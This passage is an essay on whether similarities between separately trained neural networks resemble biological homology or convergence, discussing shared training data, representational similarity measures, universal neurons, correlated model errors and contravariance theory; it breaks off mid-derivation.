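# Whether shared training data counts as common ancestry or common environment

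## Homology, convergence and the similarity of trained networks

Neural networks trained by separate teams from different random starting points often end up representing things in similar ways. Biologists explain similar traits in different organisms either by inheritance from a common ancestor or by separate evolution under similar conditions. Networks are hard to fit into this scheme because many of them learned from the same text or images, and shared training data resembles both an inheritance and an environment.

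Two language models, networks that learn to predict the next word of a text, can start from different random numbers and learn from much the same web pages, with neither copying anything from the other. If a researcher finds in each a unit that becomes active on French text, the similarity could be like that between the forelimbs of two mammals, which have the same bones because an ancestor of both had them. It could also be like that between the eyes of a squid and a human, which both have a lens and a retina although their last common ancestor had at most a light-sensitive spot.

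Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found such matches among five separately trained copies of a small language model. They recorded each neuron's activity over five million tokens (words and fragments of words), found its highest correlation with any neuron in another copy, and subtracted the highest correlation found in a randomly rotated version of that copy's layer. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. Three quarters of the way through training, 5.7% of neurons passed, and zeroing those neurons disturbed the models' predictions far more than zeroing the others. The share was 11.3% with a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.4% with a cut-off of 0.6, so the measured similarity between models depends partly on the choice of cut-off.

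The answer affects whether resemblances between networks support the platonic representation hypothesis, the 2024 claim that networks trained on different data and objectives are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. On this hypothesis, the resemblances reflect something outside the networks. Resemblances that arose independently, like those between squid and human eyes, could support such a claim, but those inherited from a common ancestor, like those between vertebrate forelimbs, mostly could not.

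### Homology, homoplasy and parallel evolution

In 1843 the anatomist Richard Owen defined a homologue as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function", and an analogue as a part that does the same job as a part of another animal. Owen could explain what made two organs "the same" only by referring to an ideal plan, or type, that both animals followed. Darwin's theory of 1859 explained that the organs correspond because the animals inherited them, with modifications, from a common ancestor.

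Eleven years later, the zoologist Lankester complained in *On the use of the term Homology in modern Zoology* that evolutionists had kept Owen's word without settling its new meaning, and that it covered two different things. He proposed "homogeny" for similarity due to inheriting a common part, and "homoplasy" for similarity due to similar outside conditions acting on parts that were alike enough to begin with. In one of his examples, birds and mammals both have four-chambered hearts, but their common ancestor probably had only three chambers, so the ventricles correspond as a whole and not one to one. Lankester attributed the separate left and right ventricles to similar demands, including maintaining body heat.

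The term "homogeny" did not catch on, and biologists now mostly use "homology" instead. Homology is similarity between organisms due to descent from a common ancestor. Homoplasy covers all other similarity, including similarity that arose by chance or because two lineages lost the same part. Convergence, the form of homoplasy most relevant here, is similarity that arose separately in different lineages, usually under similar conditions. Textbooks often also call it analogy, though Lankester wanted to reserve that word for parts with the same function, whether or not they looked alike.

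Currie, in *Comparative Thinking in Biology*, compares the explanatory definition of homology with a purely genealogical one, on which two traits are homologous just when the most recent common ancestor of their owners also had the trait. The two definitions usually agree. They would disagree if hummingbirds and vultures had descended from a winged ancestor, both lost their wings, and both evolved them again. The wings would then be homologous on the genealogical definition, although inheritance did not explain them. For networks, the definitions differ widely. A corpus, the body of text, images or other data on which a model trains, has no neurons, so on the genealogical definition it could hardly be the ancestor from which two models got a neuron, while the explanatory definition leaves that possibility open.

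In parallel evolution, two lineages separately evolve the same trait from similar starting points, using the same inherited developmental machinery. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, cite the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's example of crustaceans, which repeatedly turned their front walking legs into feeding appendages using developmental pathways inherited from a common ancestor. By the genealogical test this is homoplasy, because the ancestor lacked the appendages. Some philosophers and biologists still class it with homology, because the inherited pathways contributed so much to the trait. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same corpus, look more like these crustaceans than like the squid and the human.

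### How the verdict depends on the description

Bat wings and bird wings are homologous as forelimbs and convergent as wings. The last common ancestor of bats and birds had the forelimb bones that both groups still have, but it could not fly. Bats fly on skin stretched between very long fingers, while birds fly on feathers that grow from the forearm and a partly fused hand. Both descriptions are correct because they concern different traits of the same limb.

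The eyes of squid and humans are likewise convergent as organs with a lens, yet related genes help build eyes across very distantly related groups of animals, a pattern biologists call deep homology. Powell and Mariscal make the general point that a structure can be convergent in its gross form and homologous in its tissues, proteins or genes. They add that a trait can be more or less specific within a single level. Blubber and insulation are both anatomical traits, but many more animals have insulation than blubber.

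This freedom is easy to abuse. Currie discusses the claim that hyenas and carrion beetles have converged on a way of life because both eat corpses. When ways of life are described this coarsely, convergence is everywhere, and finding it is not much of a discovery. Most convergences disappear under a fine enough description, since lineages that arrive at the same function tend to achieve it in different ways.

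In networks too, whether two models share a trait depends on how specifically the trait is described. Many models have a unit that detects French, but far fewer have one in the fourth layer that does so by combining particular earlier units. A researcher who reports that models agree may therefore only have chosen a loose description. Anyone who asks whether two models' features are homologous has to say which description defines the trait.

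### Why convergence is evidence about environments

Kiwis inherited wings from their ancestors but do not use them to fly or swim. An inherited trait can outlast the conditions that produced it, so its presence in a species is weak evidence about what that species' surroundings require. If forty living species inherited a trait from one ancestor, all forty count as a single origin of that trait.

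Similar traits that evolved separately provide a different kind of evidence. Ichthyosaurs were reptiles, dolphins are mammals, and both evolved flippers after their ancestors took to the water. Neither group inherited its flippers from the other or from a common ancestor, so the shared demands of swimming are the obvious explanation. Currie (2013), in *Convergence as Evidence*, argues that such cases are central to confirming hypotheses about adaptation. A biologist who sees a trait go with an environment in one lineage can infer the same pairing in another, and the inference becomes safer with each further lineage in which the pairing holds.

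The inference has weak points. Losos writes in *Convergence, Adaptation and Constraint* that biologists long took convergence in similar environments as evidence of adaptation, but that more recent work has produced many competing ideas about how the two are related. Powell and Mariscal focus on whether convergent cases are independent. Lizards of the genus *Anolis* evolved similar sets of body types on separate Caribbean islands, which looks like the same experiment repeated several times. But the lizards all began with nearly the same developmental machinery, which may have made those body types easy to evolve. Ant mimicry has evolved more than seventy times, always in insects or spiders. Powell and Mariscal prefer a loose resemblance between distant groups to a close one between near relatives as evidence that an outcome would recur in a quite different history of life.

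Homology also has some value for this purpose. Selection can hold an inherited trait in place by penalizing every departure from it, as Currie notes, and the trait's persistence then reflects present conditions. But the biologist needs further evidence that selection is doing this, because inertia alone would leave the same pattern.

By the same rule, a feature shared by two networks is evidence about what the data or the task requires only to the extent that the networks developed it independently. Two networks with the same design are like the lizards, even if they share no training data.

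### What two models can have in common

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the few ingredients of training. Designers begin with an architecture, a function $f(x;\theta)$ that turns an input $x$ into an output through a long series of simple operations. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers in those operations. Two models may have the same architecture, and most current language models are variants of one, the transformer. A shared architecture resembles a shared body plan, except that models get it from engineers who read about it and copied it, not from other models.

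The designers next initialize the network by drawing every weight at random, for instance from a bell curve, $\theta_i^{(0)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \alpha^2)$. Models from separate teams have different draws. A developer can instead start from the finished weights of an existing model and train further, which is called fine-tuning. Two models fine-tuned from the same original start from copies of the same weights, and the chain of such copying is their weight lineage.

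The corpus is a set of $n$ examples, $\mathcal{D} = \{(x_i, y_i)\}$, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{P}_{\text{data}}$. In a language model, $x_i$ is a stretch of text and $y_i$ is the token that follows it. Two models' training data can be related to different degrees. The models may train on the same examples. They may share only the distribution, as when two teams collect different pages from the web. Or they may share neither but still learn from data about the same world, as when one model trains on photographs and the other on written descriptions.

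The loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is a single number for how badly the network does on the corpus. A language model's loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. Training consists of lowering it by small steps,

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)}).$$

The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting a small multiple of it from the weights, set by the learning rate $\eta$, lowers the loss. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples. The small language models that Nandan and colleagues compared had taken 300,000 such steps by the last checkpoint in the study. Two training runs can use the same loss function, learning rate and even order of batches.

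A network's features form during training updates rather than being written in by anyone. Each update depends on the corpus, the loss and the weights at the time. *Feature* here has roughly the sense that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives it: a geometric structure in the network's activity that predicts the presence of some concept and also affects how the network responds to it.

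An experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient during training, which Simon and colleagues count among the great advantages of the field, whereas a palaeontologist has to reconstruct an ancestor from fossils. Yet someone who knows the complete history of two networks may still not know whether to call their resemblance homology or convergence. More records would not help, because the uncertainty is about which ingredient of training should count as the ancestor.

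### Two alignment scores

A representation is the vector of internal activity that a network produces for an input. Comparing two networks' vectors entry by entry is useless, since the numbering of neurons is arbitrary and the vectors may differ in length. Researchers instead give both networks the same $n$ inputs and check whether inputs whose vectors are close together in one network are also close together in the other. The result is called an alignment score, where "alignment" is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.

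Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, uses all pairs of inputs at once. Let the rows of the matrix $X$ hold one network's representations of the $n$ inputs, let the rows of $Y$ hold the other's, and subtract from each column its mean. In the simplest, linear version,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it reaches 1 when one arrangement is a rotated and evenly rescaled copy of the other.

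The other score looks only at close neighbours. For each input $i$, let $N_k^X(i)$ be the set of the $k$ inputs nearest to it in the first network, and $N_k^Y(i)$ the corresponding set in the second. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap,

$$m_k(X,Y) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\lvert N_k^X(i) \cap N_k^Y(i) \rvert}{k}.$$

Suppose there are four inputs, and that each network represents each of them by one number:

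| | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Network B | 0 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

With $k = 1$, the nearest neighbour of "cat" is "dog" in both networks, and that of "truck" is "car" in both. The nearest neighbour of "dog" is "cat" in network A but "car" in network B, and that of "car" is "truck" in A but "dog" in B. The neighbours match for two of the four inputs, so the score is 0.5, where random neighbours would give one third on average. For the same eight numbers CKA is 0.84, mostly because both networks place animals at one end and vehicles at the other. Neither score is the one true similarity of the two networks, just as the limb can be correctly described as a forelimb or as a wing.

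CKA ignores rotations by design, and so does the neighbour score when it uses ordinary distances. Whether this is desirable depends on whether the comparison concerns the networks' activity or their weights. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares transformers trained from different random seeds, ranging from a two-layer toy to a small language model, and finds that they learn the same features only in the sense that some rotation aligns their directions. Activity statistics then look universal even though the weights look different from one run to the next.

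Both scores also leave out how the similarity arose. A high value could come from common descent or common conditions, just as two wings could look alike for either reason.

### Convergent learning and the universality hypothesis

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) gave the comparison of separately trained networks its evolutionary-sounding name. Li and colleagues trained four image-recognition networks with the same architecture on the same photographs, varying only the random initialization. The networks each classified just under 59% of the test images correctly. Li and colleagues then paired each unit in one network with its best-correlated unit in another. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Some features appeared reliably across networks, while others appeared in one network and had no counterpart in another. Groups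 of units often covered the same small subspace without matching one to one. The term "convergent learning" describes the outcome, that the networks' representations end up largely the same, so it does not settle whether their shared training photographs count as common ancestry or common environment.

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues made the idea a working hypothesis of interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside networks. As *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) states it, the universality hypothesis holds that similar networks trained on similar data will form similar circuits, where a circuit is a part of a network that carries out a subtask. Small networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, seemed to be a counterexample because their circuits appeared to have nothing in common. *On the geometry and topology of representations*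 argues that these networks do share the same underlying geometry, under certain conditions on how they encode their inputs. This would remove the counterexample but not prove the hypothesis.

Calling two circuits similar requires a standard, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes several. Components in two models may correspond in what they do, how deep in the network they lie, when they emerge during training, or which region of weight space they occupy. Owen used similar tests for organs, comparing their position, development and composition. Such tests can establish that two parts correspond but not why, which was roughly the position of anatomy before Darwin. The universality hypothesis does not identify the cause either. It includes "similar data" among its conditions, so networks that support it might have similar circuits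 because they inherited that data or because they adapted to it.

### Four ways to place the data

There are four possible readings of a corpus's role. Few researchers argue explicitly for any one of them, and much of the case for each comes from biology and the philosophy of biology. The last column of the table gives each reading's conclusion about the French-detecting unit in two models that were initialized separately and trained on much the same text.

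| Reading | Ancestor | Environment | Individual | Verdict on the common feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestry reading | The corpus, as material that both models receive | The loss and the training procedure | The trained model | Like homology |
| Environment reading | None in common, apart from a design that engineers copied | The corpus together with the loss | The trained model | Like convergence, or parallel evolution if the architecture is the same |
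| Weight-lineage reading | An earlier model whose weights a developer copied; these two models have none | The corpus, as the condition of rearing | One set of weights, from initialization onward | A likeness between unrelated individuals with the same upbringing |
| Inherited-environment reading | The earlier people and models that produced the text and handed it down | The same text, as it acts on each new model | The model together with the corpus it receives | Neither label fits alone |

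## The case that training data is inherited material

The best arguments for treating shared training data as common ancestry come from biologists and psychologists who were writing about other subjects. A difficulty for these arguments is that a corpus has no neurons to pass on.

### Homology as continuity of information

In 1982 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen defined homology as correspondence caused by continuity of information. *Serial homology* (Van Valen, 1994) applies this definition to the teeth of mammals. A premolar and a molar in the same jaw often have matching points and ridges, though neither tooth descends from the other. Van Valen counts this likeness as real homology because both teeth grow under copies of basically the same developmental program. On the ancestry reading, likenesses between two models trained on the same corpus are homologous for the same reason,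 though neither model descends from the other.

Structures can remain homologous even when evolution replaces the genes that build them or changes how they form, so information in this sense is not DNA sequence. The neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, forms in some vertebrates when a sheet of cells folds and in others when a mass of cells splits. Van Valen still counts all neural tubes as homologous, because the information controlling their development passed without a break along the evolutionary path between them. By the same reasoning, two networks could have homologous features even if they store those features in different neurons and learned them through different updates.

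Suppose a careless writer gives 1907 as the year a certain bridge opened, when it really opened in 1911, and hundreds of web pages repeat the error. Two developers download the pages, and each trains a model on them. Each update on one of these pages makes "1907" a likelier continuation of the bridge's name, and after enough repetitions both models output 1907. If the writer had put 1908, both would output 1908. The models match because the date passed from the writer to the pages, and from the pages to each model. This is a correspondence caused by continuity of information, even though nobody copied weights from one model to the other and their weights may not have a single number in common.

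The web pages contain the number 1907, but an environment does not usually contain a description of the traits it produces. Dolphins would have no flippers if their ancestors had stayed on land, yet sea water contains no description of a flipper.

### Language models as carriers of culture

Psychologists have described a similar, non-biological chain of transmission. In *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), later published as *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik argue that large language models are best seen as cultural technologies that help people pass on existing knowledge. As the news site The Decoder summarizes the argument, human perception and action aim at the truth about the world, whereas a language model extracts existing knowledge from text and transfers it. The paper also reports that children did better than 2023-era models at discovering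 new tools and causal structures. Newer models may perform differently, but the ancestry reading does not depend on this result.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) extend the idea from libraries and print to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what many people know into a usable form. They call large models "lossy JPEGs" of their corpora, after the image format that saves space by discarding detail. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. They add that recent models also depend on people who rate the models' answers, so people pass on more to a model than the corpus.

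These works discuss what kind of thing a model is and how people should treat it. They don't address why two models are alike, so none of them makes a claim about homology. Their ideas can still support the ancestry reading. If a model is a compressed version of its corpus, then two models of one corpus are like two abridgements of one book. A reader who finds the same statement in both learns something about the book but very little about whether the statement is true.

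### Why shared errors are evidence of descent

Editors of ancient texts use shared mistakes to work out how manuscripts are related. If two manuscripts have the same odd mistake, one scribe probably copied from the other, or both copied from a manuscript that already had it. A shared correct word is weaker evidence, because each scribe may have had a good source. Editors also give little weight to mistakes that scribes could easily make independently, such as skipping from one occurrence of a word to the next and leaving out the text in between.

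Geneticists reason in the same way about pseudogenes, the disabled remains of genes. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but humans and other apes cannot, because their gene for the last step no longer works. Their versions of the gene share some of the same damage. Guinea pigs cannot make vitamin C either, but their version has different damage. This difference shows that the two groups lost the ability separately, which the loss alone would not establish.

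In *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin's Origin* (2010), the philosopher Elliott Sober finds the principle in Darwin, who called adaptive characters "almost valueless" for working out descent. Humans and monkeys both have tailbones, and Sober explains that this is good evidence of common ancestry because tailbones are useless in humans. The torpedo shape that sharks and dolphins share is weaker evidence, because natural selection would tend to give large swimming predators that shape with or without a common ancestor.

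Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, put numbers on this. They take the probability that two species share a trait if they have a common ancestor and divide it by the probability that they share it if they do not. In their simplest model, this ratio is

$$1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{-2rt},$$

where $p$ is the probability that a species has the trait, $t$ is the time back to the common ancestor, and $r$ is the rate at which the trait changes. Suppose that $e^{-2rt}$ is 0.5. For a trait that half of all species have, the ratio is 1.5, which hardly favours common ancestry at all. For a trait that one species in a hundred has, it is 50.5.

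A shared trait is weaker evidence of common ancestry than a neutral one if selection pushed lineages towards it, and stronger evidence if selection worked against it. But Darwin's rule that useful traits are poor evidence of ancestry fails when selection holds a trait in place, because a trait that rarely changes preserves the ancestor's state for longer. Nearly all organisms use the same genetic code for the same purpose, yet Sober and Steel count it as strong evidence of common ancestry.

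The evidence also grows quickly as more descendants share the trait. Models trained separately on one corpus would form what Sober and Steel call a star, in which every descendant branches directly from the root. A star gives the weakest evidence of common ancestry of any family tree shape. Even so, if $p$ is 0.1 and $e^{-rt}$ is 0.7, the ratio is 5.4 when two species share the trait and about 2,070 when five do.

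The same reasoning applies to language models if the common text takes the ancestor's place and $p$ is the chance that a model with quite different training data would make the same error. A peculiar wrong answer that two models share could be strong evidence of common text, while shared correct answers are weak evidence because any good model would give them.

However, tailbones do nothing for humans, whereas training rewards a model for repeating the mistakes in its corpus. A model that answers 1907 is wrong about the bridge, but it has predicted its training text correctly. A shared error can therefore show that two models got something from the same text and not from the world, but not whether they inherited the text's contents or adapted to them.

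### Correlated errors across language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. This is like comparing the damage in two broken genes. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, random choices would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so random choices would agree 12.7% of the time, but the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time.

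Kim and colleagues then ran a regression to see which pairs of models agreed most. Other things equal, pairs from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face questions, and pairs with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even after controlling for company and architecture. Together, the variables explained 34% of the variation in agreement between pairs.

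Training data is not among those variables. Company is a partial proxy for it, since a developer may reuse a corpus across models, but a developer may also reuse weights. When two of Meta's Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, as one would expect if Meta built one from the other. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, though there is no publicly stated connection between the two models. Agreement this close seems more likely to come from shared weights than from shared training data.

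The regression also does not control for how tempting each wrong answer is. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and that some questions are harder. A question about compound interest may offer the simple-interest figure as an option, and careless solvers would choose it whatever text they had learned from. In Sober and Steel's terms, $p$ is high for such an error, so sharing it is weak evidence of common ancestry. The official answer may also be wrong, in which case two models that both answered correctly would be counted as sharing an error. This could explain part of the finding about accuracy. The ancestry reading explains the finding by saying that better models have learned more of the corpus, including its errors, but nothing in the regression favours this explanation.

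Models from different families still make correlated errors, though the correlation is weaker than within a family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, compared 15 models from five families on true-or-false claims, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from each model's internal activity. The average correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them with one type of classifier, and 0.42 and 0.35 with another. Copied weights are therefore unlikely to be the main cause. But there is only one way to be wrong about a true-or-false claim, so shared errors are less distinctive than matching damage in a gene, and claims that are simply hard would produce the same correlations.

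*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) has the same limitation. It put 3,000 yes-or-no questions to four models, covering ten features of each of 300 writing systems, and all four answered 172 of the questions incorrectly. If the models had erred independently and equally often, each would have needed an error rate of about 49% to produce that many shared errors, which is close to the rate expected from guessing. The errors are almost certainly not independent, but it is unclear whether the models learned them from the same descriptions of obscure scripts or the same scripts were difficult for all four.

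Some measures of shared error also exaggerate it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions with known outcomes, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It names overlapping web data, training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes, but does not separate their effects. It also defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two models that answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no training data.

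Shared errors can also have causes unrelated to knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) studied which questions 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for particular answer letters. The pattern followed the letter when Ali rotated the options, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in every rotation, a marginal excess remained. Ali traced it to the same model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

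### The common sources of web corpora

None of these studies measured how much text the models' corpora shared. Shared sources are easy to find in corpora whose makers have published the contents. The largest is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that anyone can download.

| Corpus | Text from Common Crawl | Other main sources |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 60% | Pages linked from Reddit, books, Wikipedia |
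| The Pile (EleutherAI, 2020) | 18% | Scientific papers, books, code, Wikipedia |
| LLaMA (Meta, 2023) | 82% | Code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers |
| FineWeb (Hugging Face, 2024) | 100% | None |

For GPT-3 and LLaMA, the percentages are shares of the text processed during training, which can differ from shares of the stored corpus. Leading developers now rarely publish such figures, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the corpora of their current models overlap.

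Two corpora could also have few documents in common even if both come from Common Crawl. Common Crawl releases a new snapshot every month or two, and developers use their own filters to discard most of each one. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by training models on corpora whose overlap they control.

Defenders of the ancestry reading can reply that different pages often repeat the same earlier text, such as a news agency's report or a Wikipedia article, so their common ancestor lies further back. This works well in the example of the bridge, where the careless writer is the ancestor of every page that says 1907, but less well for true statements. Thousands of pages say that Paris is the capital of France. Some of their writers copied this from other pages, but many knew it from living there. The further back one has to look for a common source, the more often the only one will be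 the fact itself.

### Whether learning is a kind of copying

A critic could object that training is nothing like inheritance. When a cell divides, it copies its DNA letter by letter, and a biologist can compare the copy with the original. No part of a model's weights corresponds to a page of its training data. Each update mixes the effects of many examples, and most of the text cannot be recovered from the weights.

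Van Valen's definition addresses part of this, because it requires continuity of information but not copying of the material that carries it. Under that definition, the neural tube counts as the same organ even though it can form in two different ways. Losing detail does not break the continuity either, since a compressed photograph still comes from the original. Models can even reproduce some often-repeated passages word for word, and it would be odd to deny that these are copies.

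A drawback of this reply is that two models could have homologous features in Van Valen's sense without having a common ancestor in the usual sense. Minelli and Fusco (2013), in *Homology*, class his definition among "proximal-cause" concepts, on which traits are homologous if the same mechanism or the same basis of information produces them. They warn that such homology need not coincide with descent from the same trait in a common ancestor. In certain beetles, related genes control the development of both legs and horns, although horns are not modified legs. This hardly matters for the date of the bridge, because both models' answers go back to one careless writer and so count as one piece of testimony.

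It matters more for a unit that detects French. The corpus contains French sentences but no French detector. Each model develops its own during training, because knowing that a passage is in French helps to predict the next word. For Van Valen, the information behind an organ is the network of developmental control that builds it. The closest equivalent in a model is the architecture and training procedure, which act on the corpus but are not part of it. The detector does reflect regularities of French that are in the corpus, as a defender of the ancestry reading could argue, but a flipper reflects the density and viscosity of water in the same way. The corpus was supposed to differ from the sea because only the corpus explicitly contains what the learner acquires.

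Van Valen's own example of teeth supports the same conclusion. Many groups of mammals have a fourth main cusp, the hypocone, on their upper molars. These groups all inherited the program for making teeth, but the hypocone evolved separately many times, from different parts of the tooth.

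## The case that training data is a selective environment

If training data is a selective environment, a corpus acts on a model as the sea acted on the ancestors of dolphins. The sea determined which bodily changes succeeded, and a corpus determines which weight changes succeed, but neither supplies any part of the result. The French detectors in two separately trained models would then be a case of convergent or parallel evolution.

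### How the loss selects

Suppose a language model in training is given "Elle a mangé une" ("She ate a"), and the next word in the corpus is "pomme" ("apple"). The model gave "pomme" a probability of 0.02, so its loss on this word is $-\ln 0.02$, or about 3.9. One update changes the weights slightly, raising the probability to 0.03 and lowering the loss to about 3.5.

The training program used the word to score the weights and did not add it to the model. Each training step changes the weights very little, and the next batch of examples may undo that change. Changes that help with many different passages, such as those that build a French detector, add up over thousands of steps, while later steps tend to overwrite a change that helped with only one passage.

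The effect of a training example also depends on the network's current weights. The sentence about the apple changes two differently initialized networks in different ways, much as a colder climate might favour thicker fur in one species and more fat in another. Siblings who inherit the same gene, by contrast, receive the same sequence.

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, compare learning with evolution. They argue that brains and artificial networks both learn by "direct fit", adjusting huge numbers of connections to huge numbers of examples without working out the rule behind them. Natural selection fits organisms to their surroundings just as blindly. In their table of parallels, the objective function, such as a loss, takes the place of natural selection, and plasticity, the capacity of connections to change and to keep the change, takes the place of inheritance.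 The network's own weights therefore correspond to heredity, because they carry earlier improvements forward, and the training examples are samples of the environment. Hasson and colleagues were not discussing homology, but their scheme treats training data as part of the environment, as the environment reading requires.

To illustrate direct fit, Hasson and colleagues trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine curve between $x=-5$ and $x=5$. The network predicted new points in that range about as well as the sine formula, but failed outside it, which they liken to an organism dying outside its niche. They then extended the range to between $-15$ and $15$, with the curve taking an arbitrary shape outside the original range. The same network, retrained on 30,000 points, fitted this curve too. They conclude that when a general-purpose network seems to have learned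 a rule, the rule is more a property of the data than of the network. If two networks had both learned the sine curve, the curve would explain their similarity without either needing to have got anything from the other.

A network can, however, reach a low loss without having adapted to a regularity. Hasson and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which researchers shuffled the labels on a set of images, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "aeroplane". The networks still learned nearly all the training labels, but could not label new images. Networks with the same architecture and learning procedure could label new images when they were trained on the correct labels. The comparison with adaptation is therefore more convincing for abilities that extend to new examples than for memorization.

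### Why hard tasks should leave few solutions

Sharing an environment does not always make organisms alike, since deserts contain both cacti and camels. Anyone who treats training data as an environment therefore needs a reason to expect separately trained networks to adapt in the same way. The contravariance principle provides one: the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size has of doing it, so the more alike any two successful networks should be. A network could tell photographs taken by day from those taken by night using the average brightness, the colour of the sky or the presence of lit windows, but it would have far fewer ways to name a thousand kinds of object in any light.

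Daniel Yamins and the philosopher Rosa Cao put the principle forward informally in 2024. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove mathematical versions of it. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map, plus a constant shift, turns one network's activity into the other's. Strong alignment requires single units to match one to one, apart from a change of scale. Their first theorem says that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, then the share of units in the earlier layer that match exactly is at least

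$$\frac{m}{d}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of units in the layer, and $m$ is the fewest units a network of the same design could use there and still do the task equally well. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires 600 of them, at least 60% must match.

The proof relies on the shape of a unit's response. A common kind of unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, after which the output rises in a straight line, so the response bends at the threshold. A linear map cannot create or remove this bend. If two networks are related by linear maps both before and after the units act, the bends that affect the next layer must lie in the same places, and the units that produce them must correspond.

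A second theorem explains why networks would be weakly aligned to begin with. If two networks agree at the last layer, they generally agree at earlier layers too, because an earlier disagreement would pass through more nonlinear steps and show up at the end. The theorem requires each layer to be minimal, meaning roughly that no unit duplicates the work of others, and it excludes certain rare combinations of weights. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason for training to lead to those combinations, but they have not ruled it out. They conclude that convergence is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks.

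It is unclear how far trained networks meet these conditions. Nandan and colleagues found close counterparts for only a small share of the neurons in their five language models. If the models had been minimal and closely aligned at every layer, most of the neurons the task required should have had counterparts. Either the models had a lot of redundancy, or their layers were not similar enough for the theorem to apply.

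Yamins and Nayebi cite stronger evidence for the principle from an experiment on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks made the activity of separately trained networks more similar, even as their weights became more different. Bat and bird wings are likewise similar in function but different in construction.

Networks trained on one corpus might also agree because they all reflect its peculiarities. In *When neural network representations converge*, van Bree (2024) contrasts this explanation, in which each network produces "a sort of echo" of the features that occur together in its dataset, with one in which the task itself constrains any efficient solution. He discusses Chen and Bonner's finding that the dimensions of activity shared by many vision networks are also the ones that best match human brain activity. Human brains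 were not trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, so a shared corpus cannot be the whole explanation. Some of the match comes from the architecture, since dimensions shared by untrained networks also predicted brain activity, though less well.

Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, propose that variety in the environment does much of the selecting. Suppose a network recognizes cows by the grass around them. It does well on photographs of farms, but every cow on a beach is an exception that adds to its loss. More varied photographs contain more exceptions, until the network does better by representing the cow's shape. Dittrich and Kinne contrast this with the simpler view that similar images, tasks and architectures are enough to make networks resemble brains. They suggest holding the data and architecture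 fixed while varying the changes of context that networks meet in training, for instance by altering the images. On their account, networks should become more brain-like when those changes resemble the ones an animal meets, even after allowing for accuracy. The two views disagree about which features of the environment matter, but neither depends on treating the corpus as an ancestor.

### When equal predictions force equal representations

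A result from identifiability theory, which studies when a model's outputs determine its inner workings, makes a more exact connection between adaptation and similarity. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, set it out for a family of models that includes many language models and image classifiers. Such a model turns an input $x$ into a final representation $f(x)$ with $M$ dimensions, and has a vector $g(y)$ for each possible output $y$. The probability of an output is

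$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

Choosing one output $y_0$ as a reference and taking the logarithm of a ratio removes the denominator:

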